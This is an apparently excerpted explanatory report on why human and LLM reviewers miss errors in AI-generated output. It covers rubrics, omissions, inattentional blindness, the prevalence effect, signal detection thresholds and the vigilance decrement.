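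Fox and colleagues also tested how much of the improvement came from the list of facts itself. When a judge had the list but still gave each note a single score, it scored flawed notes below complete versions of the same notes 63% of the time, up from 57% without the list. When it gave a separate verdict on each fact, the figure was 79%. The list therefore accounted for about 6 of the 22 percentage points of improvement, and the separate verdicts for the rest, though the gain from the list alone was small enough to be partly chance.

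These methods still missed about two thirds to three quarters of the notes with an omission. They did worst when the missing fact also appeared under another heading. The benchmark may have favoured them, because Fox and colleagues built it by listing facts from transcripts in much the same way. The team chose this approach after finding that clinicians' own reference notes contained too many errors to serve as an answer key. However, a simpler method that also checked a list of facts, but used different prompts, ranked flawed notes below complete ones about as well.

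Open questions sometimes work. In the cloud security task, one rubric included the item "does the report mention every other real weakness in the inventory?" An LLM judge using it caught all 12 reports that omitted a problem the rubric's author had not anticipated. The inventory already listed what the account contained, so the judge could check it entry by entry, whereas a conversation between a doctor and a patient has to be turned into a list first. The judge models also differed, and most of those that Fox and colleagues tested had to answer without reasoning first.

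None of this evidence shows that people need closed questions to find omissions. The physicians who checked drafted replies missed omissions about as often as other errors. The visual search experiments suggest that separate answers can help people too, but finding a missing sentence is different from finding an object in a picture.

### Errors outside the rubric

A reviewer who is busy with the items on a rubric may overlook an error that none of them covers, even a conspicuous one. Psychologists call it *inattentional blindness* when people miss something in plain view because their attention is on another task. In the best-known medical example, *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (Drew, Võ and Wolfe, 2013), 24 radiologists searched lung scans for nodules, small growths that can be cancerous. The researchers had put a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of the average nodule, in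 the last scan. Twenty of the radiologists didn't report it. According to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, eye tracking confirmed that 12 of the 20 had looked directly at it.

Wolfe and colleagues point out that no radiologist is looking for a gorilla, which weakens the comparison with ordinary misses. In the original experiment, in which a person in a gorilla suit walks through a ball game, the effect disappears if viewers know that a gorilla might appear. Reviewers of AI output usually know that it may contain unexpected errors, though not which ones.

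In *Don't blink*, Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021) ran a similar test with written text. They gave 90 physicians four radiology reports and 12 minutes to describe any abnormalities and suggest what to do next. One report on an X-ray-based scan contained a sentence that didn't belong. Half of the physicians saw a normal finding from an eye examination, that the pupils were "equal, round, and reactive to light". The others saw a line from the television series *Doctor Who* warning the reader not to blink. Three quarters of those shown the television line noticed it, but only 22% of those shown the eye finding did. Trainees and experienced physicians did not differ detectably.

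The sentence about pupils resembles the errors that language models make, because it is fluent, medically ordinary and in the wrong place. It was also harmless, and some physicians may have noticed it without thinking it worth writing down. Of the participants who mentioned either sentence, only one proposed contacting the radiology department. The low figure may therefore overstate how many physicians missed the sentence about pupils. But when the researchers tried out the materials on colleagues and told them to look for the inserted text, the colleagues found it easily.

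Both experiments show that people focused on one task can miss something obvious, and a rubric is one way of directing attention. But neither experiment compared people with and without a rubric, so they can't show that rubrics cause this kind of blindness. The aircraft studies suggest that a list can either narrow or widen a search.

### Misses after the first error

Finding one error can make a person more likely to miss the next. Radiologists noticed this when readers who had found one fracture in an image overlooked another. They named it *satisfaction of search* because they thought the first find satisfied readers, who then stopped looking. As Wolfe and colleagues recount, later research contradicted the idea that readers simply quit early, and some psychologists now prefer the neutral name *subsequent search misses*.

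In the checklist experiment by Nartker and colleagues, people missed 1.3% of particular objects when the display contained one and 4.5% when it contained two. This happened even though they had to answer yes or no for every target on the list, which should have kept them searching. The miss rate for general targets was about the same whether they appeared alone (18.5%) or with a particular object (18.1%). Another laboratory study, *The Manifestation of Incidental Findings in Different Experimental Visual Search Paradigms*, found no drop in accuracy for the second target. The effect of a second target seems to depend on the material, and in these experiments it was much smaller than the effect of general wording.

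Reviewers of AI output would face this problem whenever a draft contains more than one error. A clinician who corrects a wrong dose may feel finished with the draft and send it with the ibuprofen sentence still in it. That might explain why physicians left planted errors in some of the drafts they edited, though the study of drafted replies didn't test this. A rubric that ends as soon as the reviewer marks a draft as faulty would guarantee such misses, because nobody would complete the remaining items.

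### Separate marks or one overall score

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of rubric, based on how finely they divide a judgement. A holistic rubric leads to one overall judgement, an analytic rubric gives each aspect of quality its own mark, and an atomic rubric consists of yes-or-no items. With analytic and atomic rubrics, somebody has to decide how to combine the results, and that decision can matter as much as the items.

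Averaging can hide a serious error. Fox and colleagues averaged their LLM judge's verdicts on about 38 facts per note. Complete notes scored 0.953 on average and notes with an omission scored 0.929, because one missing fact barely changes an average of 38. With the cut-off set to wrongly flag 2.1% of complete notes, the average caught 7.6% of the notes with an omission. Using the same verdicts to flag any note missing a critical fact caught 20.6% at the same false alarm rate.

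Counting every failure equally causes the opposite problem. When Fox and colleagues widened their rule to include facts of middling importance, the judge caught 59% of notes with an omission but wrongly flagged 36% of the complete ones, because good notes often leave out such facts. The ten items had the same problem on RAGTruth, where a single borderline inference was enough to fail a sound answer. When Asgari and colleagues put the same ten items in one paragraph and asked the judge for a single verdict, it passed 75% of the sound answers instead of 41%.

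With an overall verdict, however, a judge can notice a serious fault and then discount it. Zhang and colleagues found that LLM judges did this even with good human-written rubrics. In one case, the user wanted a complete replacement for some existing code. The judge noted, as the rubric required, that the second answer was incomplete, but preferred it anyway for its better explanation. The results for LLM judges favour a rubric that separates faults that should each be enough to reject an output from items that only affect its score. A drafted reply with dangerous advice should then fail, however polite and well organised it is.

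Reviewers who mark several qualities separately may still let a general impression influence those marks, which psychologists call the *halo effect*. A reviewer who likes the tone of a reply may also give it a higher mark for accuracy without checking the facts. Ten marks from such a reviewer contain less information than they appear to, and splitting the rubric into more items wouldn't necessarily help.

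### Agreement is not detection

Organisations often judge a rubric by whether two graders using it give the same marks. A good rubric can improve agreement considerably. Fox and colleagues had pairs of language models grade how serious it would be to leave a given fact out of a clinical note. Without a written rubric, one pair's agreement was barely above chance, with a kappa of 0.18. With a rubric, another pair reached 0.66. The second pair also came from different model families and graded different facts, so the rubric may not explain the whole difference. In a comparison within one model family, a model's grades with and without the rubric agreed at a kappa of 0.39.

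This rubric helped the models decide how much each fact mattered, but it could not have helped either model find an omission, because the researchers had already supplied the facts. In inspection terms, it improved decision but not search. Two clinicians who used the same rubric on separate material matched its existing grades exactly in 25 of 32 cases and were never more than one grade away, which is also a result about decision.

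A rubric can make two graders agree more often while they catch fewer errors between them. Suppose 20 of 100 replies contain an error and neither grader flags any of the other 80.

| | Errors each grader catches | Errors both catch | Errors caught by at least one | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric, graders look in different places | 10 | 5 | 15 | 0.44 |
| Shared rubric, graders look in the same places | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 |

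Suppose an AI output contains 20 errors and two graders each miss half of them. If their misses are independent, the pair will miss about five errors. If a shared rubric leads both graders to catch the same ten errors, they will agree perfectly but miss the other ten. This could plausibly happen wherever a rubric covers some kinds of error and not others. Scenario-based reading reduces the overlap by having readers look for different kinds of error.

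Graders could also agree because they respond to the rubric more than to the output, so consistent marks don't prove that anyone has read the output closely. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a small LLM judge did this with rubrics for medical conversations. For each of 493 rubric items, another small model wrote one answer meant to satisfy it and one meant to violate it. The judge's verdict changed in the expected direction only 37.7% of the time. A separate program predicted the judge's verdicts better than chance from the wording of the rubric items alone. Part of this result could be because some items are easier to satisfy than others. Some of the answers may also not have satisfied or violated the items as intended, and the judge was far weaker than current models.

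### Standards that change during grading

People often discover what they want from an output only after reading several. Shankar and colleagues reported this in 2024 in their work on EvalGen, a tool for building automatic checks of AI output. Asgari and colleagues summarise that work as showing that users' standards shifted as they graded. A grader might at first accept replies that don't say when to seek urgent care, then see one where the omission is plainly dangerous and reject such replies from then on. The early and late marks then reflect different standards, even though the written rubric is the same. The share of outputs flagged could therefore change even if their quality doesn't.

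Writing the rubric in advance and keeping it fixed avoids the inconsistency, but also preserves any gaps its author failed to anticipate. The cloud security experiments illustrate this tradeoff with LLM judges. A model drafted the rubric without seeing any graded reports, then revised it after seeing 36 reports with human-style pass or fail labels. The revision removed the requirement for advice on fixing problems and added the open item that later caught all 12 unanticipated omissions.

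Asgari and colleagues had Claude models revise rubrics for ambiguity and gaps without labels showing which outputs were sound, and the revisions made the rubrics worse. The models added requirements to the hand-written rubric, and the share of sound reports that passed fell from 97% to 6%. They also deleted the open item from the rubric developed using labels because they judged it too vague, and the catch rate for unanticipated omissions fell from 100% to between 8% and 25%.

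The researchers measured what the deleted items had contributed using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among members of a team. It works as if the items were added to the rubric one at a time in random order, with credit for catching a faulty output going to the first item that fails it. If three items would each have failed the output, each comes first a third of the time and so gets a third of the credit. If only one item would have failed it, that item gets all the credit, and deleting it would let the error through. The same calculation for sound outputs gives each item its share of the blame for false alarms.

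Of 186 items the models deleted, 78 had caught at least one faulty output that no other item caught, and only two had contributed to any false alarms. The models had removed useful items and kept the ones that caused false alarms. People who edit a rubric by reading it through could make the same mistake, because an item's wording doesn't show which errors it alone has caught.

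## Why do reviewers miss more when errors are rare?

People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. Psychologists call this the *prevalence effect*. In the 2005 experiment that made it widely known, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers search for tools in cluttered pictures, somewhat like X-rays of luggage, with no time limit. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the pictures did.

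The number of misses still fell. In 1,000 pictures, those rates mean 35 missed tools out of 500 in the first case and three out of ten in the second. Someone who assumed the 7% miss rate still held would have expected less than one missed tool in the second case. Similarly, when an AI system improves, its reviewer may miss fewer errors in total, even though they catch a smaller share of those that remain.

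### Radiologists, baggage screeners and factory inspectors

Professionals doing work that matters to them might be less affected by rarity than volunteers. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested this with 14 radiologists at one hospital who specialised in breast imaging. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 100 mammograms, 50 of which showed cancer, into the radiologists' ordinary screening work. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported noticing an inserted case. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in one laboratory session, where half of the cases showed cancer.

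The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in their daily work and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance.

The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than the base rate. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation can't explain the result, because the radiologists had more reason to be careful with what they took to be real patients. But flagging a healthy woman's mammogram leads to further tests in the clinic, while it had no consequences in the laboratory. That difference alone could have made the radiologists more willing to flag cases in the laboratory.

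A stricter threshold may not be the whole explanation either. The average rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory. If d′ had stayed at 1.8, a threshold strict enough to lower the false alarm rate to 20% would have raised the miss rate only to about 17%. The lower d′ in the clinic could be due to chance, since only one radiologist read each inserted case there, or the radiologists may have searched less thoroughly. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, suggests that rarity might cause half of the errors in cancer screening, but this assumes that rarity explains the whole gap between clinic and laboratory.

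Wolfe reports similar effects among cytologists, who examine cervical smears, and newly trained airport screeners. In the airport study, described in Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, screeners looked at X-rays of five sets of bags. Guns, knives and bombs were rare in every set except the fourth. The screeners detected a larger share of them in that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth, when weapons were rare again. Practice might explain some of this, but the result also suggests that people respond to how often they expect a target, and that their expectations can lag behind how often one appears.

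People also seem more likely to miss a particular kind of target when that kind is rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rarest items may also have been harder to recognise, since players had less practice with them. Similarly, a reviewer checking an AI system that often makes mistakes could still miss a dangerous dose if most of the mistakes are clumsy phrases and very few are dangerous doses.

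Industrial researchers, including Harris in 1968 and Fox and Haslegrave in 1969, studied how the defect rate affects inspection. Drury's *Integrating Human Factors Models into Statistical Quality Control* notes that in many studies, both misses and false alarms changed systematically with the quality of incoming items. Quality control plans usually assumed that inspectors' error rates were constant, so a factory that improved its production could have overestimated how many of the remaining defects its inspectors would catch.

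In Embrey's (1976) laboratory studies of inspection, people adjusted their thresholds appropriately when the defect rate changed between sessions, provided they received feedback. They also adjusted to changes within a session if somebody warned them in advance. As in the airport study, people's expectations mattered as well as the rate itself.

### A stricter threshold and a shorter search

Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) found in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search* that as targets became rarer, people needed more evidence before they reported one and decided sooner that a picture contained none. Their sensitivity (d′) didn't change, and neither did the time they took to report a target they had found. Wolfe and Van Wert concluded that rarity affects both the judgement of each object and the decision to stop looking. A change in the overall decision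 threshold alone could not explain the results.

A clinician with a stricter threshold for flagging errors might notice the sentence about ibuprofen in an AI-drafted reply, feel a slight doubt and let it pass because the drafts are nearly always fine. If the clinician instead stopped searching sooner, they might never open the medication list.

Eye tracking supports the second cause. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* cites evidence that many misses of rare targets happen because the person answers without ever looking at the target. Such misses are already common in radiology, where more than a third of missed cancers result from an incomplete search.

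*Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times* (Becker, Rodriguez and Pontious, 2022) supports the earlier suggestion that people learn when to stop searching from the targets they find. Becker and colleagues point out that people outside the laboratory rarely learn what they have missed and may know only about their successes. In their experiment, they made a target appear near where a person was looking to control how long it took to find. How long people took to find targets affected how long they searched when there was no target.

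Fleck and Mitroff proposed in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* that another cause is people pressing the wrong key out of habit. Twenty young adults searched for tools among photographs of other objects, taking less than three seconds on average to respond. Half of them could correct their previous answer by pressing a key during the next picture. The table shows the results, with d′ and the threshold (c) calculated from the average rates of the group that couldn't make corrections.

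| Pictures with a tool | Missed, no corrections | False alarms, no corrections | d′ | c | Missed, with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.7 | 0.6 | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.7 | 1.0 | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.7 | 1.4 | 10% |

In the group that couldn't correct its answers, the error rates look like a change of threshold, with no change in d′. But when tools were rarest, the group that could correct its answers initially missed 27% of them, then corrected enough answers to reduce this to 10%. They had often recognised the tool but answered too quickly. You therefore can't tell from a pair of error rates whether someone judged the evidence too weak or just kept pressing the usual key.

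Fleck and Mitroff concluded that rarity has no effect when people can correct themselves. Their evidence is weak because each group had only ten people, and the rise from 4% to 10% might be real even though it wasn't statistically significant. They also considered habit an unlikely explanation for misses in radiology, where a reader typically spends 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray. Habit could well affect a reviewer who approves hundreds of short AI outputs with the same key, but it is less likely to affect one who edits a long letter.

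### Feedback

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. Each compared a condition in which targets were rare, usually 2% to 5% of trials, with one in which they appeared about half the time. People's thresholds for reporting a target were on average 1.8 standard deviations stricter when targets were rare, which is very large by the usual conventions in psychology. The change in d′, a measure of how well people distinguish targets from non-targets, was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Professionals and novices did not differ detectably.

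The size of the shift is less certain than its direction. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which can happen when researchers don't publish weak results. Caruso and colleagues also had to leave out more than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that otherwise qualified, because they lacked enough data. Even so, the range they estimate for future studies includes only shifts toward a stricter threshold for rare targets.

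The shift was almost one standard deviation larger when people got feedback after every answer than when they got none. When targets are rare, most feedback confirms that the person was right to answer "absent", which may strengthen the habit of answering that way. Feedback after a block of trials had no detectable effect, but all six comparisons came from one publication. Caruso and colleagues suggest that laboratory studies with constant feedback may overstate the shift that occurs in workplaces where people seldom learn right away whether they were correct.

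This probably applies to most reviewers of AI output. A clinician doesn't learn a second after sending a reply whether it contained an error. But reviewers may still miss more errors when errors are rare, even without immediate feedback. Fleck and Mitroff's participants received no feedback and still missed 31% of the rarest tools, though they knew in advance roughly how rare the tools would be. Reviewers can form similar expectations from weeks of sound drafts or from advertised accuracy figures, such as the 96% given to participants in the heart-sound experiment.

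### The best threshold when errors are rare

Signal detection theory can be used to calculate how strict a reviewer should be to minimize the total harm from misses and false alarms. Let p be the base rate, and let x be the suspicion an output raises, measured from the midpoint between the peaks for sound and faulty outputs. If the two bell curves are equally wide, as is usually assumed, a faulty output is e^(d′x) times as likely as a sound one to raise suspicion x.

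Multiplying this ratio by p/(1 − p) gives the odds that the output is faulty. Flagging pays when those odds, multiplied by the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm, exceed 1. Solving for x gives the best threshold:

threshold = ln[(1 − p)/p × cost of a false alarm/cost of a miss] / d′

The miss rate is the share of faulty outputs that fall below this threshold. For example, if a reviewer has a d′ of 2, the base rate is 2%, and misses and false alarms are equally bad, the formula gives a threshold of ln(49)/2, or about 1.95. The curve for faulty outputs peaks at 1, so the threshold is 0.95 standard deviations above the peak, and the reviewer misses 83% of faulty outputs.

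| Base rate | Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Best threshold | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 16% | 16% |
| 20% | 1 | 0.69 | 38% | 5% |
| 2% | 1 | 1.95 | 83% | 0.2% |
| 2% | 20 | 0.45 | 29% | 7% |

The reviewer is equally good at telling faulty outputs from sound ones in every row. At a 2% base rate, if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the best threshold produces about 17 misses and two false alarms in 1,000 outputs. Keeping the threshold that was best at 50% would produce only three misses but 156 false alarms. Approving everything would produce 20 mistakes, hardly more than the 18 or so at the best threshold, so the review would be nearly worthless if both kinds of mistake are equally bad.

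If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold produces about six misses and 72 false alarms. The midpoint is the best threshold at this base rate only if a miss is 49 times as bad as a false alarm.

A rubric doesn't change how often errors occur or how often reviewers expect them. A clinician who has just read 200 sound drafts will expect the next one to be sound, even with a rubric. A rubric can still help if it improves sensitivity (d′), the reviewer's ability to tell errors from sound work. If 2% of drafts contain errors, and misses and false alarms are equally bad, raising d′ from 2 to 3 would lower the optimal miss rate from 83% to 42%. A rubric that explains how serious an error is might also change how bad reviewers consider a miss. A clearer definition of an error that reviewers could already recognise would not change that judgement or improve sensitivity.

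### How long is checking worth the time?

A reviewer also has to decide how much time to spend looking for evidence. *Counting the Bandages* offers a mathematical model of this decision, based on search theory that Koopman developed for the US Navy in the 1940s. In the model, a reviewer spends V minutes checking a draft. If the draft contains an error, the chance of finding it in that time is

P(found) = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

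where κ (kappa) is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. Fixing an error takes R minutes, and a missed one costs M minutes of somebody's time later on. The reviewer should keep checking until the chance that the draft still contains an undiscovered error falls to a break-even rate:

break-even rate = κ / (M − R)

In the paper's example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes ten, and missing it wastes ten hours, or 600 minutes. Finding an error therefore saves 590 minutes, so the break-even rate is 5/590, or about 0.85%. At that rate, another minute of checking has about a 0.17% chance of finding an error, so it saves an average of one minute, the same amount of time it takes.

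The table applies the example to AI systems with different error rates.

| AI's error rate | Best checking time | Outputs that still contain an error | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 0.85% | 3% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% | 8% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 0.85% | 42% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 0.85% | 85% |
| 0.5% | none | 0.5% | 100% |

As long as the AI's error rate stays above 0.85%, improving the AI reduces the time that a reviewer who knows the rate spends checking, but the same share of outputs still contain an error after review. Below 0.85%, checking isn't worth the effort, so the reviewer stops, and further improvements in the AI do reduce the errors that get through. The reviewer remains just as good at finding errors but gives up sooner as the AI improves, so the share of errors they miss rises from 3% to 100%.

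The exact result depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that each draft contains at most one error that matters, the chance of finding it follows the curve above, repairs always work, and there are no false alarms. It also assumes that the reviewer knows the AI's true error rate, accounts for all the later harm from a miss, and decides in advance how long to check. If the reviewer instead stops on finding an error, the share of outputs that still contain one is no longer constant, but rises from 0.60% when the AI's error rate is 30% to 0.84% when it is 2%. With other search curves, the share also changes as the AI improves.

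Nobody has tested the constant share on people. *Counting the Bandages* tested parts of the model on an AI reviewer that could look up nine lines in company accounts. When the reviewer had the true error rate, it checked more as that rate rose. In 96% of cases, it looked up either nothing or all nine lines, and it switched from nothing to all nine somewhere between error rates of 2% and 5%. No errors got through when it looked up all nine, whereas the model predicts that a few always will.

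In the model, reviewers also miss more errors when they underestimate the error rate. If they think it is a tenth of its true value, they check too little and, in the example, let through ten times as many errors, provided they still check at all. This mistake wastes about 33 minutes per draft, including time lost later, while overestimating the rate tenfold wastes about seven minutes. The AI reviewer also checked too little when its instructions put the error rate at 3% and the true rate was 30%. It looked up nothing in 29 of 40 drafts, and 22.5% of the finished drafts contained an error. No finished draft contained an error when the instructions gave the true rate.

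Reviewers can't easily find out whether a system is good enough to leave unchecked. To be 95% confident that its error rate is below 0.85%, someone would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors, and even that assumes they would have caught any error that was there.

### Is it a mistake to miss rare errors?

Evans and colleagues think the prevalence effect is probably useful in everyday life. Someone who sees a strange light in the sky is usually right to doubt that it is a flying saucer. It can also be sensible to stop a search early. *Seeing Beyond Salience and Guidance* describes the decision to stop as weighing the time saved against the risk of missing the target. Wolfe compares it to picking blueberries, where it makes sense to move to another bush before the first one is bare. But a radiologist who moves on from one patient's scan because the next might be more rewarding does not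 serve the first patient well.

The participants in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment were stricter about reporting a tool than they should have been if misses and false alarms were equally bad, but rarity doesn't seem to have been the reason. With a d′ of 3.7, the formula gives a best threshold of 0 when half of the pictures contain a tool and about 1.0 when 2% do. Participants who couldn't correct their answers had thresholds of about 0.6 and 1.4. They were too strict even when tools were common, and their threshold rose by about 0.8 when tools were rare, which is no more than the formula gives. This comparison assumes that participants chose to raise their threshold, but some of the shift was evidently habit, since nobody benefits from pressing "absent" after seeing a tool.

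The radiologists' results suggest that people consider how bad each kind of error is. If missing a cancer were only as bad as flagging a healthy woman's mammogram, then with the d′ of 1.4 measured in the clinic and a base rate of 1%, the best threshold would miss more than 99% of cancers. The radiologists missed 30%, as if missing a cancer were about 80 times as bad as a false alarm. If they expected the usual base rate of 0.3%, the ratio would be more than 250. These are rough figures from small samples, but a 30% miss rate alone is not evidence that the radiologists failed to weigh the consequences.

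However, reviewers may have less to lose from a missed error than others do. The clinician spends the time checking, while the patient suffers most of the harm from a miss. In the example from *Counting the Bandages*, if the reviewer counts only 60 of the 600 minutes attributed to a miss, the break-even error rate rises from 0.85% to 10%. From that narrow point of view, the reviewer would be acting sensibly by approving every draft unread from a system that is wrong 9% of the time.

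People can also be persuaded to flag more. Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, had people without medical training look for cancers in mammograms, 4% of which contained one. Some participants repeatedly received false reports that they were missing about 40% of the cancers and that most people missed 20%. They then missed fewer cancers than those who received no reports, but raised more false alarms, and their d′ did not change detectably. In another experiment, emphasising the medical importance of the task also reduced misses. These results are consistent with people adjusting their threshold for flagging according to what they believe about their work and its consequences. Participants in both experiments could correct their previous answer, so slips of the finger are unlikely to explain the results.

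Even a reviewer who weighs the costs correctly can apply the wrong base rate to a particular output. Suppose an AI system makes errors in 2% of its replies overall but in 15% of its replies to patients who take blood thinners. A reviewer whose threshold for flagging errors suits the 2% rate would flag far too few of the replies to those patients. With a d′ of 2 and equal costs, the reviewer would miss 83% of the errors in those replies, compared with 45% at the best threshold for a 15% base rate.

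### From pictures to text

The evidence that people miss more when targets are rare comes mostly from studies of pictures. All 29 publications that Caruso and colleagues combined were about visual search. The threshold calculation still applies to any material, because it needs only a base rate, the harm done by each kind of mistake, and a reviewer who has to decide on uncertain evidence. The effort model arguably suits text better than pictures, because an object in a photograph takes a moment to examine, while checking one sentence in a draft can mean opening a patient's records or rerunning a calculation.

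Giving up early would also look different with text. A person who gives up on searching a picture stops scanning it, but a reviewer may read every word of a letter and still give up early by not looking anything up. Time spent on the page would then be a poor sign of how thoroughly the reviewer had checked it.

Some research on judgements suggests the opposite. Caruso and colleagues describe a study in which Levari and colleagues asked people to sort items into categories without feedback. In one version, participants decided whether proposed scientific experiments were unethical. As clearly unethical proposals became rarer, participants began to reject borderline ones they would have accepted before. In later experiments with other materials, feedback could reverse this pattern and make people stricter about what counted as a target.

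Reviewers of AI output could therefore show both patterns. On a rubric item such as "the tone is respectful", a grader who sees few rude replies might start to mark down replies that are merely brisk, which would raise the false alarm rate. On an item such as "the dose is correct", where finding an error requires looking up the dose, the same grader might check less often as errors become rare, which would raise the miss rate. The existing experiments don't establish whether this happens, but the possibility is a good reason to measure the items separately.

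A direct test would give two groups of reviewers the same faulty drafts, mixed with a few sound drafts for one group and many for the other. This would be difficult to run because the second group would have so much to read. If 2% of its drafts were faulty, it would need 5,000 drafts to include 100 faulty ones, and reviewing them would take 250 hours at three minutes each.

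## How do workload and time on task affect misses?

People who watch for rare events usually detect fewer of them as a session goes on, even when the events are just as frequent. This finding comes mostly from laboratory tasks that look little like reading a document, so it may not fully apply to reviewers of AI output. In almost any kind of checking, people also tend to miss more errors when they have less time for each item.

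### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British airmen on long flights over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for blips that marked German submarines. According to the book chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection*, they missed more blips the longer they watched, despite extensive training and an obvious motive to do well. The Royal Air Force asked for research, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth turned the job into a laboratory test.

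Shalev describes the test in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. A six-inch pointer moved around a blank white face in equal steps, one per second. Twelve times in 20 minutes, or about once in 100 steps, it skipped a step, and participants had to report it. Some participants watched for one hour, some for two, and others for two half-hour sessions with a half-hour break between them.

Detection dropped after the first 30 minutes and stayed low, but people who took a break recovered completely. In another version, participants received a telephone message encouraging them to try harder after an hour, and their detection rose sharply. Telling people in advance to be especially alert during a supposedly dangerous period made no difference.

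Psychologists call this fall in detection the *vigilance decrement*. Many later experiments found that it is complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and that at least half of it happens in the first 15. Its size varies. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reproduces results from three early laboratories, where people detected roughly 67% to 85% of the signals at the start and between just over 50% and about 75% by the end. In all three, the share of signals missed at the start was larger than the later increase in misses, so a fresh reviewer may still miss many errors.

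### Lost sensitivity or a stricter threshold

The vigilance decrement could come from lower sensitivity (d′), a stricter threshold for flagging errors, or both, and the remedy depends on the cause. Reminding reviewers how much harm a miss can do might correct a threshold that has become too strict, but it wouldn't restore lost sensitivity.

Researchers have disagreed since the 1960s about why detection falls over time. By 1977 Swets, who helped to develop signal detection theory, had concluded that people's thresholds consistently become stricter with time, and that this often explains the whole fall. But Klein and Feltmate describe a 1995 meta-analysis of 138 conditions from 42 studies that found a loss of sensitivity in the vast majority of conditions. The average effect size was 0.73 and the median was 0.55.

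When people judged letters or numbers and could see everything they needed at once, the predicted loss was near zero at the slowest pace and grew as items came faster. When they had to compare them with something they had to remember, a slower pace did not reduce the loss. This may be a reason for a clinician checking an AI-drafted reply to keep the medication list open instead of relying on memory, although none of these experiments used documents.

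Some of the measured loss of sensitivity may also be an artefact, because a stricter threshold for responding can look like lower sensitivity when false alarms are already close to zero. Thomson and colleagues tested this in 2016 by asking people to respond to words for four-legged animals. One group also saw occasional words for other creatures, which caused more false alarms. When the researchers analysed only the responses to these two kinds of words, they found that people's thresholds had become stricter but their sensitivity had not fallen. Critics replied that Thomson and colleagues had ignored much of the earlier evidence.

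Attention can also lapse altogether. Suppose a reviewer normally catches 60% of errors and wrongly flags 3.1% of sound outputs, then starts passing one output in five without processing it. The catch rate falls to 48% and the false alarm rate to about 2.5%. By the usual formulas, sensitivity (d′) falls from 2.1 to 1.9 and the threshold (c) rises from 0.8 to 1.0, although the reviewer judges the other four in five outputs exactly as before.

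Newer studies separate lapses of attention from lost sensitivity by varying how obvious the signals are, because an inattentive person misses even the obvious ones. In *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, McCarley, Gyles and colleagues (2026) attribute the decline in detection over time to stricter thresholds for reporting a signal, lapses and changes in guessing, with no loss of sensitivity. An earlier study by McCarley and Yamani also found some loss of sensitivity, but later work with the same method mostly hasn't. If the newer results apply to reviewers, someone near the end of a long session can still recognise an error but lets more doubtful outputs pass and reads some without attention.

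### Exhausted or bored

One explanation of the decrement is that watching is hard work that uses up a limited supply of attention. Another is that watching is so dull that the mind wanders. A third is that people begin by expecting too many signals, then report fewer as they learn how rare the signals are. Craig found strong support for the third explanation in a 1978 analysis of 30 published studies.

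The three explanations suggest different things about a reviewer.

| Explanation | When the miss rate should rise most | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Depleted attention | After a run of difficult drafts | Breaks, or fewer checks per draft |
| Under-stimulated mind | After a run of easy, similar drafts | More varied or interesting work |
| Adjusted expectations | After a run of sound drafts, even if the reviewer is rested | Coming across errors more often |

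There is evidence for each explanation. In *Vigilance decrement and mind-wandering in sustained attention tasks*, people had to hold back a habitual response when a rare item appeared. Their success rate fell from 59% to 50% over four blocks when the task was demanding, but stayed at about 65% when it was less demanding. This favours depletion, but Klein and Feltmate cite a criticism that the standard version of this task is too easy to test vigilance well, and that errors on it reflect a readiness to respond.

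Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) also review experiments that favour boredom as the explanation for declining vigilance in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. In some, people did better when the task was more engaging or more varied. In one study, performance held up at an intermediate mental load but fell at low and high loads, though researchers haven't always replicated this.

Greater motivation and interest can also reduce the decline in vigilance, as they did in two studies that Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) describe in *Advances in vigilance research*. That would be surprising if people had simply run out of attention. The editors conclude that no single explanation covers all the results. A reviewer could easily be overloaded by a 20-page report and bored by 50 form letters, so a measure that helps with one might not help with the other.

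### Minutes per draft

According to research that See and colleagues cite, inspectors miss defects when they have too little time and raise false alarms when they have too much. Perhaps someone who keeps looking at a defect-free item eventually finds something odd about it.

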